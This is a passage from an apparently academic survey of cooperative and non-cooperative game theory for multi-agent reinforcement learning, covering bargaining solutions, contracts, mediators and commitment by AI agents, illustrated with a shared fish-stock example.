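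Serrano calls a coalition in such a model a "black box", because v gives a coalition's payoff without the actions that produce it. If we start from a game with actions, we have to construct v, and what two boats can earn usually depends on what the third does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set v(S) to the total that S can guarantee when everyone else tries to minimize it. Kohlberg and Neyman explain why this measures threats badly. In their matrix example, the method lets player 1 use Up to secure its own payoff and Down to reduce player 2's, as if it could play both. The resulting division is 3.5 and 2.5, and it stays the same when Down lowers player 1's own payoff further.

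In 1963, Harsanyi replaced the guarantee with a difference. Let D(S) be the value of the zero-sum game in which S acts as one player, everyone else acts as the other, and S's payoff is its own total minus that of the others. Kohlberg and Neyman show that Harsanyi's solution has a simple formula. For each coalition size, take the average of D(S) over the coalitions of that size that include agent i. The value of agent i is the average of these numbers over all sizes. With two agents, this is Nash's formula. With three, agent 1 gets

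⅓ · [ W + D({1}) − ½ · (D({2}) + D({3})) ].

They also show that no other rule satisfies the same five properties. Four resemble Shapley's, and the fifth, balanced threats, requires each agent's value to be zero if D(S) is zero for every coalition, including the coalition of all agents.

### The cooperative solution of a Markov game

In their 2015 paper, Kohlberg and Neyman extended this solution to stochastic games. Only the assumption about agreements changes. With transferable reward, the procedure is:

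1. Treat all the agents as a single agent and solve the resulting MDP. Its value is W.
2. For every coalition S, solve the two-player zero-sum stochastic game between S and everyone else, in which S's reward is its own total minus the others' total. Its value is D(S).
3. Combine these numbers with the averaging formula.

When one agent has the better boat, W is again 60. Each agent's best threat is to take, which puts agent 1 ahead by 2 whenever the stock is Full, so D is 2 / 0.19, or about 10.5. Agent 1 gets 35.26 and agent 2 gets 24.74, the same as before, because mutual taking is both the stationary equilibrium and the best pair of threats.

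Every stochastic game with transferable payoffs has exactly one cooperative solution, whether or not the agents discount. This holds even for long-run average payoffs with three or more agents, where nobody knows whether an ε-equilibrium always exists. The solution does not require such an equilibrium because it uses only an MDP and two-player zero-sum games. For two agents, it can also be much easier to compute than an equilibrium, but the number of coalitions roughly doubles with each additional agent.

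The solution can reveal an advantage that is otherwise hard to see. Kohlberg and Neyman give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Down | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

If player 1 plays Up, it gets 1 more than player 2, whatever player 2 does, so D is 1. The highest total is 3, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. The split is unequal even though the set of feasible payoffs is symmetric and each player can guarantee itself 0.

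If the agents can't transfer reward, Kohlberg and Neyman look for exchange rates between their payoffs. They compute the solution as if transfers were possible at these rates and accept it if the agents can reach the same payoffs without transfers. In the example with the better boat, suppose that agent 2's reward counts 0.574 times as much as agent 1's. The total is then 47.2 and D is 12.8, so agent 1 gets 30 and agent 2 gets 17.2, which is 30 in agent 2's own units. Mutual restraint already gives each agent 30, so they don't need a transfer. Such a solution always exists, but there may be several when the game has more than two agents.

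*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to measure threats over time. HS-S uses the same formula as Kohlberg and Neyman and assumes that a coalition would carry out its threat forever. Coco-S treats each state as a matrix game whose payoffs are the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A threat then lasts only one step, after which the agents receive their agreed values again. These values must be consistent, meaning that applying the formula in every state returns the values that went into it.

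Both methods always give the same values for two agents but can differ for three or more. Chen and colleagues prove that Coco-S has a unique solution for two agents and for three agents with two states, and conjecture that this holds in general.

Coco-S also gives a schedule of payments. In each state s, the agents choose the joint action a* with the highest total, and agent i receives

bᵢ(s) = Vᵢ(s) − [ rᵢ(s, a*) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a*) · Vᵢ(s′) ].

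A negative number means the agent pays, and the payments add up to zero. For the agent with the better boat, the formula gives 35.26 − (3 + 0.9 · 35.26), or about 0.53 per step, as we found above.

According to Chen and colleagues, these payments make cooperation individually rational, meaning that each agent gets at least what it could guarantee on its own. But the agreement still isn't self-enforcing, because agent 2 earns about 2.47 in a step if it restrains and pays, and 5 if it takes and keeps everything.

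Chen and colleagues also tested both methods in small games with more than two agents. The methods usually identified the same agents as being in the stronger position, but in asymmetric games the values and payments could differ substantially. Value iteration with Coco-S converged in all their experiments, while correlated-Q often failed to converge with more than two agents. To reduce computation, they estimated the values from a random sample of coalitions. In a game with 12 agents, which has 4,095 coalitions, a sample of 3,000 made the computation much faster and kept errors fairly small.

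### Negotiation as a game

A cooperative solution specifies the agreement but not how the agents reach it. Nash proposed modeling the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game and checking whether its equilibrium gives the same agreement. Game theorists call this the Nash program. In an earlier paper, also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) announced that he could derive his solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation.

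In Nash's demand game, both agents name the share they want at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get their disagreement values. At the shared stock, the agents would divide a gain of 49.5. Any two demands that add up to exactly 49.5 form an equilibrium, and so do two demands for the full amount.

Nash reduced the number of equilibria by making the agents slightly unsure how large the gain is. Let G(x) be the probability that it is at least x. If the agents demand x₁ and x₂, agent i expects to gain xᵢ · G(x₁ + x₂). At the best demand, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is zero:

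G(x₁ + x₂) + xᵢ · G′(x₁ + x₂) = 0.

G and its derivative G′ have the same values for both agents, so x₁ must equal x₂. As the uncertainty shrinks, each agent's share approaches half of the true gain, which is Nash's bargaining solution.

Rubinstein's 1982 model has the agents take turns making offers. Each rejection shrinks the gain to a fraction β of its previous size. The agent making an offer concedes just enough for the other to accept, which is β times what the other could keep by making the next offer. If the proposer keeps a share x, then

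1 − x = β · x, so x = 1 / (1 + β).

With β = 0.9, the proposer keeps 52.6 per cent. This split is the only subgame perfect outcome, even though the game has many Nash equilibria. As β approaches 1, the shares approach equality.

Nash (2008) later applied the same idea to coalitions in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*. In his model, a coalition forms when one player makes a move accepting another player, or an existing coalition, as its agent.

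The results depend on the procedure. Serrano describes another one in which the agents first bid for the right to make a proposal, and the winning bid determines the probability that the other agent can respond with a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. This leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A trivial procedure can even support any solution by carrying it out if everyone agrees to it and imposing a bad outcome otherwise. Deriving a solution from a procedure is therefore informative only if real agents might plausibly negotiate that way.

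These procedures don't remove the need for enforcement either. Nash acknowledged that his model requires "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Rubinstein's game ends when an agent accepts an offer, so neither agent can go back on it. The shared-stock Markov game continues after the agents agree, so they could break their agreement at the next step unless the game itself includes some form of enforcement.

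Harsanyi recalled that Nash's early papers at first led researchers to develop cooperative and non-cooperative theory as almost separate subjects. In the 1970s, researchers turned to non-cooperative models, including models of negotiation, partly because of the Nash program. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, notes that non-cooperative models of how coalitions form now often assume binding agreements, as cooperative models do. His survey also covers work by Abreu and Pearce, who extended Nash's analysis of threats to stochastic games with contracts.

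### What each model takes as given

| Model | Input | Prediction | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov game with an equilibrium concept | states, actions, rewards, transitions | policies from which no agent gains by deviating | which of several equilibria the agents reach |
| Bargaining problem | feasible payoffs and a disagreement point | one payoff for each agent | where the disagreement point comes from, how the agents negotiate |
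| Coalitional game | a total for every coalition | one division or a set of divisions | what the members do to earn the total |
| Cooperative solution of a Markov game | the Markov game, with binding agreements and threats | the highest total and its division | what makes agreements and threats binding |
| Nash program | a negotiation procedure and enforcement of its result | the agreement that the agents reach | why they use this procedure |

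The bargaining, coalitional and stochastic-game solutions described here all assume an efficient outcome, so they can't explain why talks fail. If two agents could sign an enforceable contract but still empty the stock every other step, the cooperative solution predicts their behavior incorrectly. A negotiation model can account for such failures. In Nash's demand game, for instance, both agents may demand the whole gain and end up with 5.26 each.

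## Writing commitments into a Markov game

The cooperative solutions assume that agreements are binding without explaining what enforces them. A modeller can instead build the enforcement into the game by adding actions for making promises, states that record them and penalties for breaking them. The enlarged game is still a non-cooperative Markov game, so we can analyse it by looking for equilibria.

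### Contracts that transfer reward

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds contracts to a Markov game. A contract θ specifies a payment θᵢ(s, a) to each agent i for every state s and joint action a. A negative payment means the agent pays. The payments always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. A contract can also include a one-time payment on signing.

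The enlarged game starts with a short negotiation:

| State | What the agents do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 may propose | agent 1 names a contract θ | θ awaits an answer |
| θ awaits an answer | every agent accepts or refuses | the original game, with θ in force only if all accept |
| s, no contract | choose actions as before | original rewards and transitions |
| s, θ in force | choose actions as before | original transitions; agent i gets rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a) |

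If only one contract is possible, the shared-stock game grows from two states to six. Two are for the negotiation, and the other four are Full and Empty, each with and without the contract.

Suppose the contract makes an agent that takes from a Full stock pay 2 to the other. If both take, the payments cancel out.

| Actions in Full | No contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
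| only agent 1 takes | 5, 0 | 3, 2 |
| only agent 2 takes | 0, 5 | 2, 3 |
| both take | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent restrains, an agent now gets 3 whether it takes or not, but taking may empty the stock. If the other agent takes, restraining gives 2 and taking gives 1, and restraining also leaves some chance that the stock survives. Restraint is therefore better in both cases, and mutual restraint is the only stationary equilibrium. Each agent gets 30 and never has to pay.

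A smaller payment can also work. Without a contract, an agent that takes once from a restraining partner expects 30.65 instead of 30, so any payment above 0.65 makes this deviation unprofitable. The payment of 2 would therefore still deter it if the agents collected the payment only a third of the time.

The agents must fix the payments before they act. Under an alternative called gifting, agents can give each other reward at any step but are never obliged to. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

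### Why the contract is efficient and the division is not equal

Their main theorem is that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximizes welfare. It assumes that the agents observe the state and each other's actions, that only one agent proposes contracts, and that nobody can avoid a payment the contract requires. The possible contracts must also allow any payment up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. For the shared stock, this limit is 50. The theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state, which now includes the contract.

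The proof has four steps:

1. An agent that refuses gets its value without a contract. The proposer can therefore keep at most the highest possible welfare minus the other agents' no-contract values.
2. The proposer can reach this limit. It chooses policies that maximize welfare and proposes a large fine for any agent that departs from them. On signing, every other agent also pays the proposer whatever it would gain from the contract.
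3. The others are now indifferent between signing and refusing. If they refused, the proposer could win them over with a tiny extra payment, but an even tinier one would also work, so it would have no best offer. In equilibrium they therefore sign.
4. A contract with lower welfare can't give the proposer as much unless some other agent gets less than it would by refusing, and that agent would refuse.

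At the shared stock, the highest possible welfare is 60. If refusing a contract leads to mutual taking, agent 2 gets 5.26 by refusing. Ignoring discounting during the negotiation, agent 1 can therefore propose mutual restraint with a signing payment of 24.74 from agent 2. This leaves agent 2 with 5.26 and agent 1 with about 54.7, compared with 30 each under Nash bargaining. Agent 1 has this advantage only because the procedure lets it make a final offer that agent 2 can't counter.

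The division also depends on what happens if an agent refuses to sign. If the agents would then follow the trigger policy and get 30 each, agent 2 won't pay anything to sign. The theorem excludes history-dependent policies like the trigger policy.

The theorem fails if both agents can make proposals, although that might seem fairer. An agent can use a wasteful contract to change what the others would get if they refused a later one. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agents agree that only one of them will cooperate. Their rewards then add up to −3 per round, although mutual cooperation would give −2. As an alternative, Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, which may reduce welfare. In the shared-stock example, a limit would not reduce welfare. If the only permitted contract were the payment of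 2 for taking, with no signing payment, each agent would get 30.

Enforcing a contract also requires evidence of who did what. If the next state always reveals which agent deviated, the payments can depend on the current and next states alone. The shared stock doesn't meet this condition, because an Empty stock doesn't show who took from it, and a lone taker leaves the stock Full half the time. The payments therefore have to depend on the agents' actions or catches.

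### Training agents to make contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with 2, 4 and 8 agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game called Emergency Merge. They ran each setup five times. In each game, the proposer chose a single number. In Harvest, it was a payment of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. In Cleanup, where cleaning the river earns nothing, it was a reward of up to 0.2, paid by the other agents, for each piece of waste removed. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and the cars ahead of it lose only 1, so the ambulance can pay them to let it through.

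In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible welfare at all three group sizes. In harder games, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse. The proposer had to choose contracts before the agents had learned how to act under them, so it estimated the contracts' value poorly.

A two-phase method called MOCA addresses this problem. In the first phase, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts and learn what each is worth. In the second, their play stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA roughly matched or beat the welfare reached by a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way. Where MOCA beat the controller, the controller had to search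 a much larger set of joint actions. But in the public goods game, both the controller and ordinary learning with contracts did better than MOCA.

In these experiments, the researchers had already worked out which behaviour each contract should reward or penalize, so the agents only had to find a suitable amount. Choosing the terms would be much harder in a game where nobody knows what causes the waste.

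### Planners outside the game

A planner could also impose fines or subsidies without asking the agents, as a government does with taxes. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) argue that if we treat such changes to rewards as payments from a third party, we should ask how small they can be and still make agents cooperate.

For the shared stock, a fine of 0.65 for taking is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and it costs the planner nothing because nobody takes. If the planner instead pays agents to restrain, it must offer each about 0.45 whenever the stock is Full, for as long as they restrain. These payments cost about 9 in total after discounting.

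A planner doesn't need anyone's consent, but it needs power over all the agents and enough knowledge of their rewards to set the right amounts. Changing a program's reward function also may not change the interests of the people who use it. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. A designer can write the cars' rewards, but nobody can write the rewards of the people who use them.

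### Agreeing on actions instead of payments

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, propose a model without transfers, because changing agents' rewards may not be feasible. In a Markov commitment game, every step has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
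3. If all agents commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, every agent chooses an action freely.

An agent therefore has three policies: one for proposing, one for committing, and one for acting when there is no agreement. The state doesn't need to store commitments, since each lasts for only one step.

Suppose both agents at the shared stock propose restraint, commit only if the other proposes restraint, and take if there is no agreement. Each then gets 30. If one agent refuses once, both take, so it gets 1 and the stock is Empty in the next step. Its expected return is 1 + 0.9 · 27 = 25.3. Proposing to take leads to the same result because the other agent then refuses. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium even though the agents' policies don't depend on the past.

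Zhu and colleagues prove that in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the opportunity to commit makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if one agent always refuses, the other can't bring about an agreement alone. Unlike the theorem on formal contracts, this result doesn't guarantee that the agents will commit.

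To help agents find good agreements, Zhu and colleagues developed differentiable commitment learning (DCL). When an agent adjusts its proposals, it takes into account how they affect the other agents' decisions to commit. It can use the others' actual policies or its own estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement:

λ · Σⱼ min{0, Qⱼ(s, m) − Qⱼ(s, a)}.

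Here m is the joint proposal, a is what the agents would do without agreement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agents can still refuse, but with this term their training is no longer entirely selfish, because the others' losses also affect what each agent proposes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. Agents trained independently or with MOCA ended up defecting. MOCA's failure is surprising, because Christoffersen and colleagues had reported full cooperation in a two-agent game with the same incentives. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. They gave all the methods the same learning rates and network sizes, which may have suited some better than others.

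DCL also did best in a 16-step game on a small grid, and in a repeated game where one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1. In the repeated game, no agreement about a single step benefits both agents. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, so each gained a net 1 every two steps.

In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, DCL agents with the penalty accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals, in groups of up to ten. If the agents share the pool equally, the highest possible welfare is half a unit per agent. Groups of two and three came very close to this, but groups of five earned a total of 1.989 out of a possible 2.5, and groups of ten earned 3.659 out of 5. These totals are consistent with agreements in which about four of the five agents, or seven of the ten, contribute and the others contribute nothing.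 A contributor in the group of five still gains 0.2 from such an agreement, so it has a reason to accept. Training time rose from 4 hours for two agents to 32 hours for ten.

### Mediators

A mediator is a separate decision-maker that chooses actions for any agent that commits to it, whereas the device in a correlated equilibrium only recommends actions. Ivanov and colleagues build on work by Monderer and Tennenholtz, who proved that in symmetric games some mediator can achieve the highest possible welfare while every agent is willing to commit to it.

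In the shared-stock example, the mediator could restrain on behalf of both agents if both commit, and take on behalf of an agent that commits alone. Once agent 2 has committed, agent 1 gets 30 by committing too and at most 5.26 by never committing.

With three or more agents, some may stay out of a commitment to exploit the others. Suppose three agents each decide whether to contribute one unit to a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. A mediator that maximizes its members' welfare contributes for any two agents that commit. Each member then gains 1/3, while the third agent gains 4/3 by staying out, more than the 1 it would gain by joining. If the mediator instead contributes for a pair only 75 per cent of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, so it no longer benefits from staying out. Each member's expected gain in a pair also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4, but this has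 no effect when all three join.

Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators with two constraints: members must do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders must do no better than they would as members. With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute for a pair 77 per cent of the time, close to the theoretical answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rewards were:

| Number of agents | No mediator | Welfare only | Constrained |
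|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Longer commitments make mediation easier because agents compare total rewards over the whole period. In a ten-round version with three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.478 when agents could leave after any round and 0.986 when they had to commit for all ten. The unconstrained mediator improved from 0.145 to 0.963.

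A mediator that maximizes only total welfare may also sacrifice one of its members. In one test, mutual cooperation gave two agents 2 each and mutual defection gave them 1 each, but agent 2 could also give up its own payoff so that agent 1 got 5. The unconstrained mediator learned to make this sacrifice for agent 2, and agent 2 stopped committing. The best mediator that both agents would accept mixes cooperation and sacrifice equally, which gives agent 1 3.5 and agent 2 1, the same as agent 2 gets from mutual defection. The constrained mediator learned a mixture closer to 60 per cent cooperation, which left agent 2 slightly better off.

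Mediators often persuade agents to commit by punishing those that don't. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) warn that this tends to harm everyone. Their mediator instead aims to improve outcomes for the agents that delegate to it without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased welfare in random matrix games, a restaurant recommendation game and a sequential social dilemma. When its model of what the agents wanted was wrong, welfare fell gradually toward its level without a mediator.

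A safe Pareto improvement is a commitment with a stronger guarantee, since it leaves every party at least as well off however the agents would have played the original game. Suppose two owners send agents to the stock where nets tangle, without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach. The owners could fit the nets with a release, so that mutual taking gives each agent 0 instead of −2. Nobody is worse off if the agents behave as before. But if the agents know about the release, they have less reason to hold back, and the symmetric equilibrium would change from one worth about 19 to each agent to mutual taking, worth 0. The improvement is safe only if the agents keep acting as though a tangle still gives each of them −2.

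### Conditional commitments and programs that read each other

Agents can also make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), each player in a one-shot game chooses a commitment device, such as an agent with fixed instructions, that selects the player's action based on the other player's device.

In one of their examples, a couple getting divorced can hire flexible or tough lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If cooperating means restraining and being aggressive means taking, the rewards for one step at a Full stock are:

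| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| No lawyer, restrains | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

A player who takes without a lawyer gets the same payoff as one with a tough lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, so both players hiring one is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, they cooperate even though they play only once.

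Conditional commitments can contradict each other if they respond to actions. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Similarly, if agent 1 commits to copying agent 2's action and agent 2 commits to doing the opposite of what agent 1 does, no pair of actions fits both commitments. The problem disappears if each device responds to the other *device*, as the lawyers do, because every pair of devices then determines one pair of actions.

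With a suitable set of devices, equilibria can produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax value. Folk theorems for repeated games support much the same payoffs, but only if the players are patient. Each player submits a plan, which is a probability distribution over joint actions, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part (0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3) and use it to draw a joint action from the plan. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks its number at random, so the players don't need a mediator or a shared seed. If the plans don't match, each player plays its fallback action, chosen to hold the other to its minmax value.

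Kalai and colleagues contrast their model with Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code. At the shared stock, both agents could submit a program that restrains if the other program has exactly the same text, and takes otherwise. An agent that submitted a different program would then face a partner that takes. But the program would also take if the partner's code differed only by a single space. More flexible programs designed to predict each other may never finish running.

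Tennenholtz's result covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomizing independently. In one game, the highest equal payoffs they can reach this way are 3⅛ each, while the joint draw gives each player 5.

### What the mechanisms require

| Mechanism | What it enforces | Who enforces it | What must be observable | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal contract | transfers of reward | whoever collects the payments | states and actions | the proposer, if it makes a final offer |
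| outside planner | fines or subsidies | the planner | the actions it fines or rewards | depends on the planner's aims |
| Markov commitment game | the proposed actions, if all commit | the environment | proposals and commitments | depends on which proposals the agents accept |
| mediator | the actions of agents that commit | the mediator | who has committed, and its members' observations | members, perhaps unequally |
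| conditional commitment | each device's response to the other | whatever makes the device irrevocable | the devices | any division above the minmax values |
| program equilibrium | the programs' outputs | the computer that runs them | source code | divisions that independent randomizing can reach |

Making commitments possible doesn't determine which commitments agents will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They think non-binding talk would usually be enough for the two to coordinate. Talk is less likely to be enough when the parties prefer different contracts.

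Commitments can also serve as threats. Suppose agent 1 commits first to taking about 76 per cent of the time if agent 2 always restrains, and to always taking otherwise. If agent 2 accepts, it gets about 5.4, slightly more than the 5.26 from mutual taking. Agent 1 gets about 33.7. Compared with mutual restraint, agent 1 gains less than 4 and agent 2 loses almost 25. If both agents make this commitment at the same time, neither meets the other's condition, and both take forever.

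Whoever runs the enforcement also gains power over the agents. At the shared stock, mutual restraint is worth 24.7 more to each agent than mutual taking. A sole enforcer could charge each agent almost that much, and both would still sign. A mediator has even more control because it chooses its members' actions. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the mediator is benevolent and runs centrally, so that no agent can pretend to commit. They leave open whether cryptography could replace the central mediator. When their unconstrained mediator tried to sacrifice agent 2, that agent's only protection was to refuse to commit.

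## Why AI agents are modelled non-cooperatively, and when that fails

In every mechanism of the previous section, the enforcement came from outside the original game. Researchers usually analyse agents that lack such mechanisms with non-cooperative game theory, often without arguing for the choice. Hu and Wellman, for example, simply describe general-sum stochastic games as a noncooperative setting. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, want AI systems to cooperate but work mostly with non-cooperative theory, noting that the cooperative kind assumes a mechanism for enforcing agreements. Zhu and colleagues name non-credible commitments as a key reason why cooperation fails. The full argument, reconstructed from remarks like these, has four steps:

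1. The designer fixes the states, actions, transitions and rewards.
2. No action lets an agent add an enforcement mechanism that the game doesn't already contain.
3. A promise is therefore only a message. It may change what the others expect, but not what the sender gains by breaking it.
4. So an analyst should predict only self-enforcing outcomes, which no agent gains by abandoning alone.

Self-enforcing outcomes can be cooperative, as the trigger policy shows. But in a game that agents play only once, the predicted outcome can be bad for both even if they want almost the same thing. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an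 agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does best by choosing 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2.

Messages might still help agents settle on one of several equilibria. At the slowly recovering stock, mutual restraint is already an equilibrium, so an agreement to restrain would seem to need no enforcement. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes Aumann's counterargument that the other agent learns nothing from a promise to restrain. Whatever an agent plans to do, it is better off if the other restrains. It gets 30 instead of 0 when it restrains, and 27.5 instead of 3.8 when it takes, so it would promise restraint in either case.

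The first three steps show that agents can't bind themselves. The fourth also requires that they predict one another correctly, because otherwise they don't reach an equilibrium.

### Two meanings of "fixed rules"

A short version of the argument is that AI agents can't change their rules. The first three steps follow if this means the rules of the game. But if it means an agent's own decision rule, it suggests the opposite conclusion, because an agent whose policy is fixed after training can't break a promise that the policy keeps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through, and a fixed policy that others can verify meets this definition. Whoever trained the agent made the commitment, because the agent never had the choice.

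For example, suppose the shared stock lasts ten steps and rewards are not discounted. By backward induction, two agents that reconsider at every step always take, and each earns 5. Now suppose Company 1 instead releases an agent with a frozen trigger policy, and Company 2 can inspect this agent before choosing its own. Company 2's best choice is an agent that restrains for nine steps and takes in the tenth, which earns 9 · 3 + 5 = 32. Company 1's agent earns 27.

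In the last step, company 1's agent holds back, although it would earn 1 more by taking. Company 1 benefits because its agent can't reconsider. If the company corrected this apparent flaw, company 2 would do best with an agent that takes one step earlier, and company 1 would earn only 24.5.

A similar effect occurs when people delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants acted more fairly in bargaining games when a programmed agent played for them. The review suggests that delegation works as a commitment, because participants can't change their strategy during the game in response to the other side's moves.

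A frozen policy can also be a threat. In the game with tangling nets, a company that visibly releases an agent that always takes can expect 34.5, because the other company's best reply is an agent that always restrains and gets nothing.

Freezing a policy has less effect if others can't inspect it, since they can learn about it only from the agent's behaviour. And if a company can replace its agent or update it overnight, the commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers the possibility that people will reprogram their agents' preferences, or that these preferences will change during a game.

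### Training, deployment and the game between developers

While agents train together, their policies keep changing, so no policy is a commitment. The outcome depends on the learning algorithms and the initial policies. Once the agents are deployed with frozen policies, they have no strategic choices left, even if the policies respond to the history of play. An analyst can calculate or simulate what they will do. The developers make the strategic choice when they decide which agents to release.

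Suppose that two companies each choose one of three agents for the original shared stock, with γ = 0.9 and no last step. The companies' payoffs are the agents' values from Full:

| | Company 2: always restrain | Company 2: always take | Company 2: trigger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1: always restrain | 30, 30 | 0, 34.5 | 30, 30 |
| Company 1: always take | 34.5, 0 | 5.26, 5.26 | 9.5, 4.5 |
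| Company 1: trigger policy | 30, 30 | 4.5, 9.5 | 30, 30 |

This is a non-cooperative game between companies in which each moves once. It has two equilibria in which neither company randomizes. In one, both release the trigger policy, and in the other, both release an agent that always takes. The companies don't need a contract to sustain the trigger-policy equilibrium, which is the better one, but each has to expect the other to choose it. If company 1 releases its agent first and company 2 can inspect it, they no longer have to rely on those expectations. Company 1 chooses the trigger policy, and company 2 then gets 30 with an agent that cooperates and only 9.5 with one that always takes.

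Program equilibrium treats the designers who submit the programs as the players. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this sidesteps the question of how a program itself should reason. They think this may be appropriate, since people design AI systems, but they would also like a theory of how the agents should reason.

An agent's rewards may also differ from what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) represents this with two payoff tables for the same actions, one for the agents and one for the principals. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's reward is higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and congestion leaves the passengers with payoffs of 2 and 3. If the first car shared its passenger's preference for the beach road,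 it would go that way, and the passengers would get 4 and 6.

Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants. A cooperation problem can remain even when control is perfect. They prove that in some games with two agents and two actions each, each agent shares its principal's preferences and responds optimally, but welfare at the only equilibrium is close to the worst possible. Making each company's agent more obedient would therefore not help with the shared fish stock if the companies care only about their own catch.

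Their paper doesn't focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies a related choice, in which each principal gives a report to a proxy that then acts on the principal's behalf. The principals' game is equivalent to the original game without the strategies that no report would make the proxy follow. Delegation therefore doesn't make agreements between principals binding, but it can change the outcome by removing tempting options. In 58 per cent of 60,000 randomly generated games, the possible gain from deviating was smaller when only the strategies the proxy could follow were available than when every action was.

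### Agents from different equilibria

The table for the two companies contains only three agents. If all history-dependent policies are available, the folk theorem implies a huge number of equilibria. The companies can then choose different ones even if both want to cooperate, as Stastny and colleagues showed with separately trained agents.

Such a mismatch may go unnoticed at first. Suppose that company 1 releases the trigger policy and company 2 releases the penance policy, under which an offender lets the other agent take once and both then return to restraint. As long as neither agent makes a mistake, a test of any length would show perfect cooperation. Then agent 2 takes once by mistake. The next time the stock is Full, it lets agent 1 take, but agent 1 keeps taking after that. Agent 2 treats this as a new offence, and soon both take every time. The companies would have found the problem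 only by testing how their agents respond to mistakes.

Agents that share a rule for dividing gains can also clash if they start from different beliefs. Suppose both agents use Nash's bargaining solution to divide the 60. Agent 1 believes it has the better boat and asks for 35.26. Agent 2 believes the boats are equal and asks for 30, so their demands add up to more than 60.

*AI Mediators* (2026) treats the design of AI agents as a strategic choice and argues for mediating it to promote welfare, fairness and stability. The paper applies mediation to automated bargaining agents, using data from interactions between language models.

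Companies can also sign contracts about the agents they release, so the assumptions of cooperative game theory fit companies more easily than they fit agents. But courts don't enforce every agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperation between pricing algorithms can be collusion, which hurts customers, and an agreement to collude is usually illegal.

### Enforcement that the model leaves out

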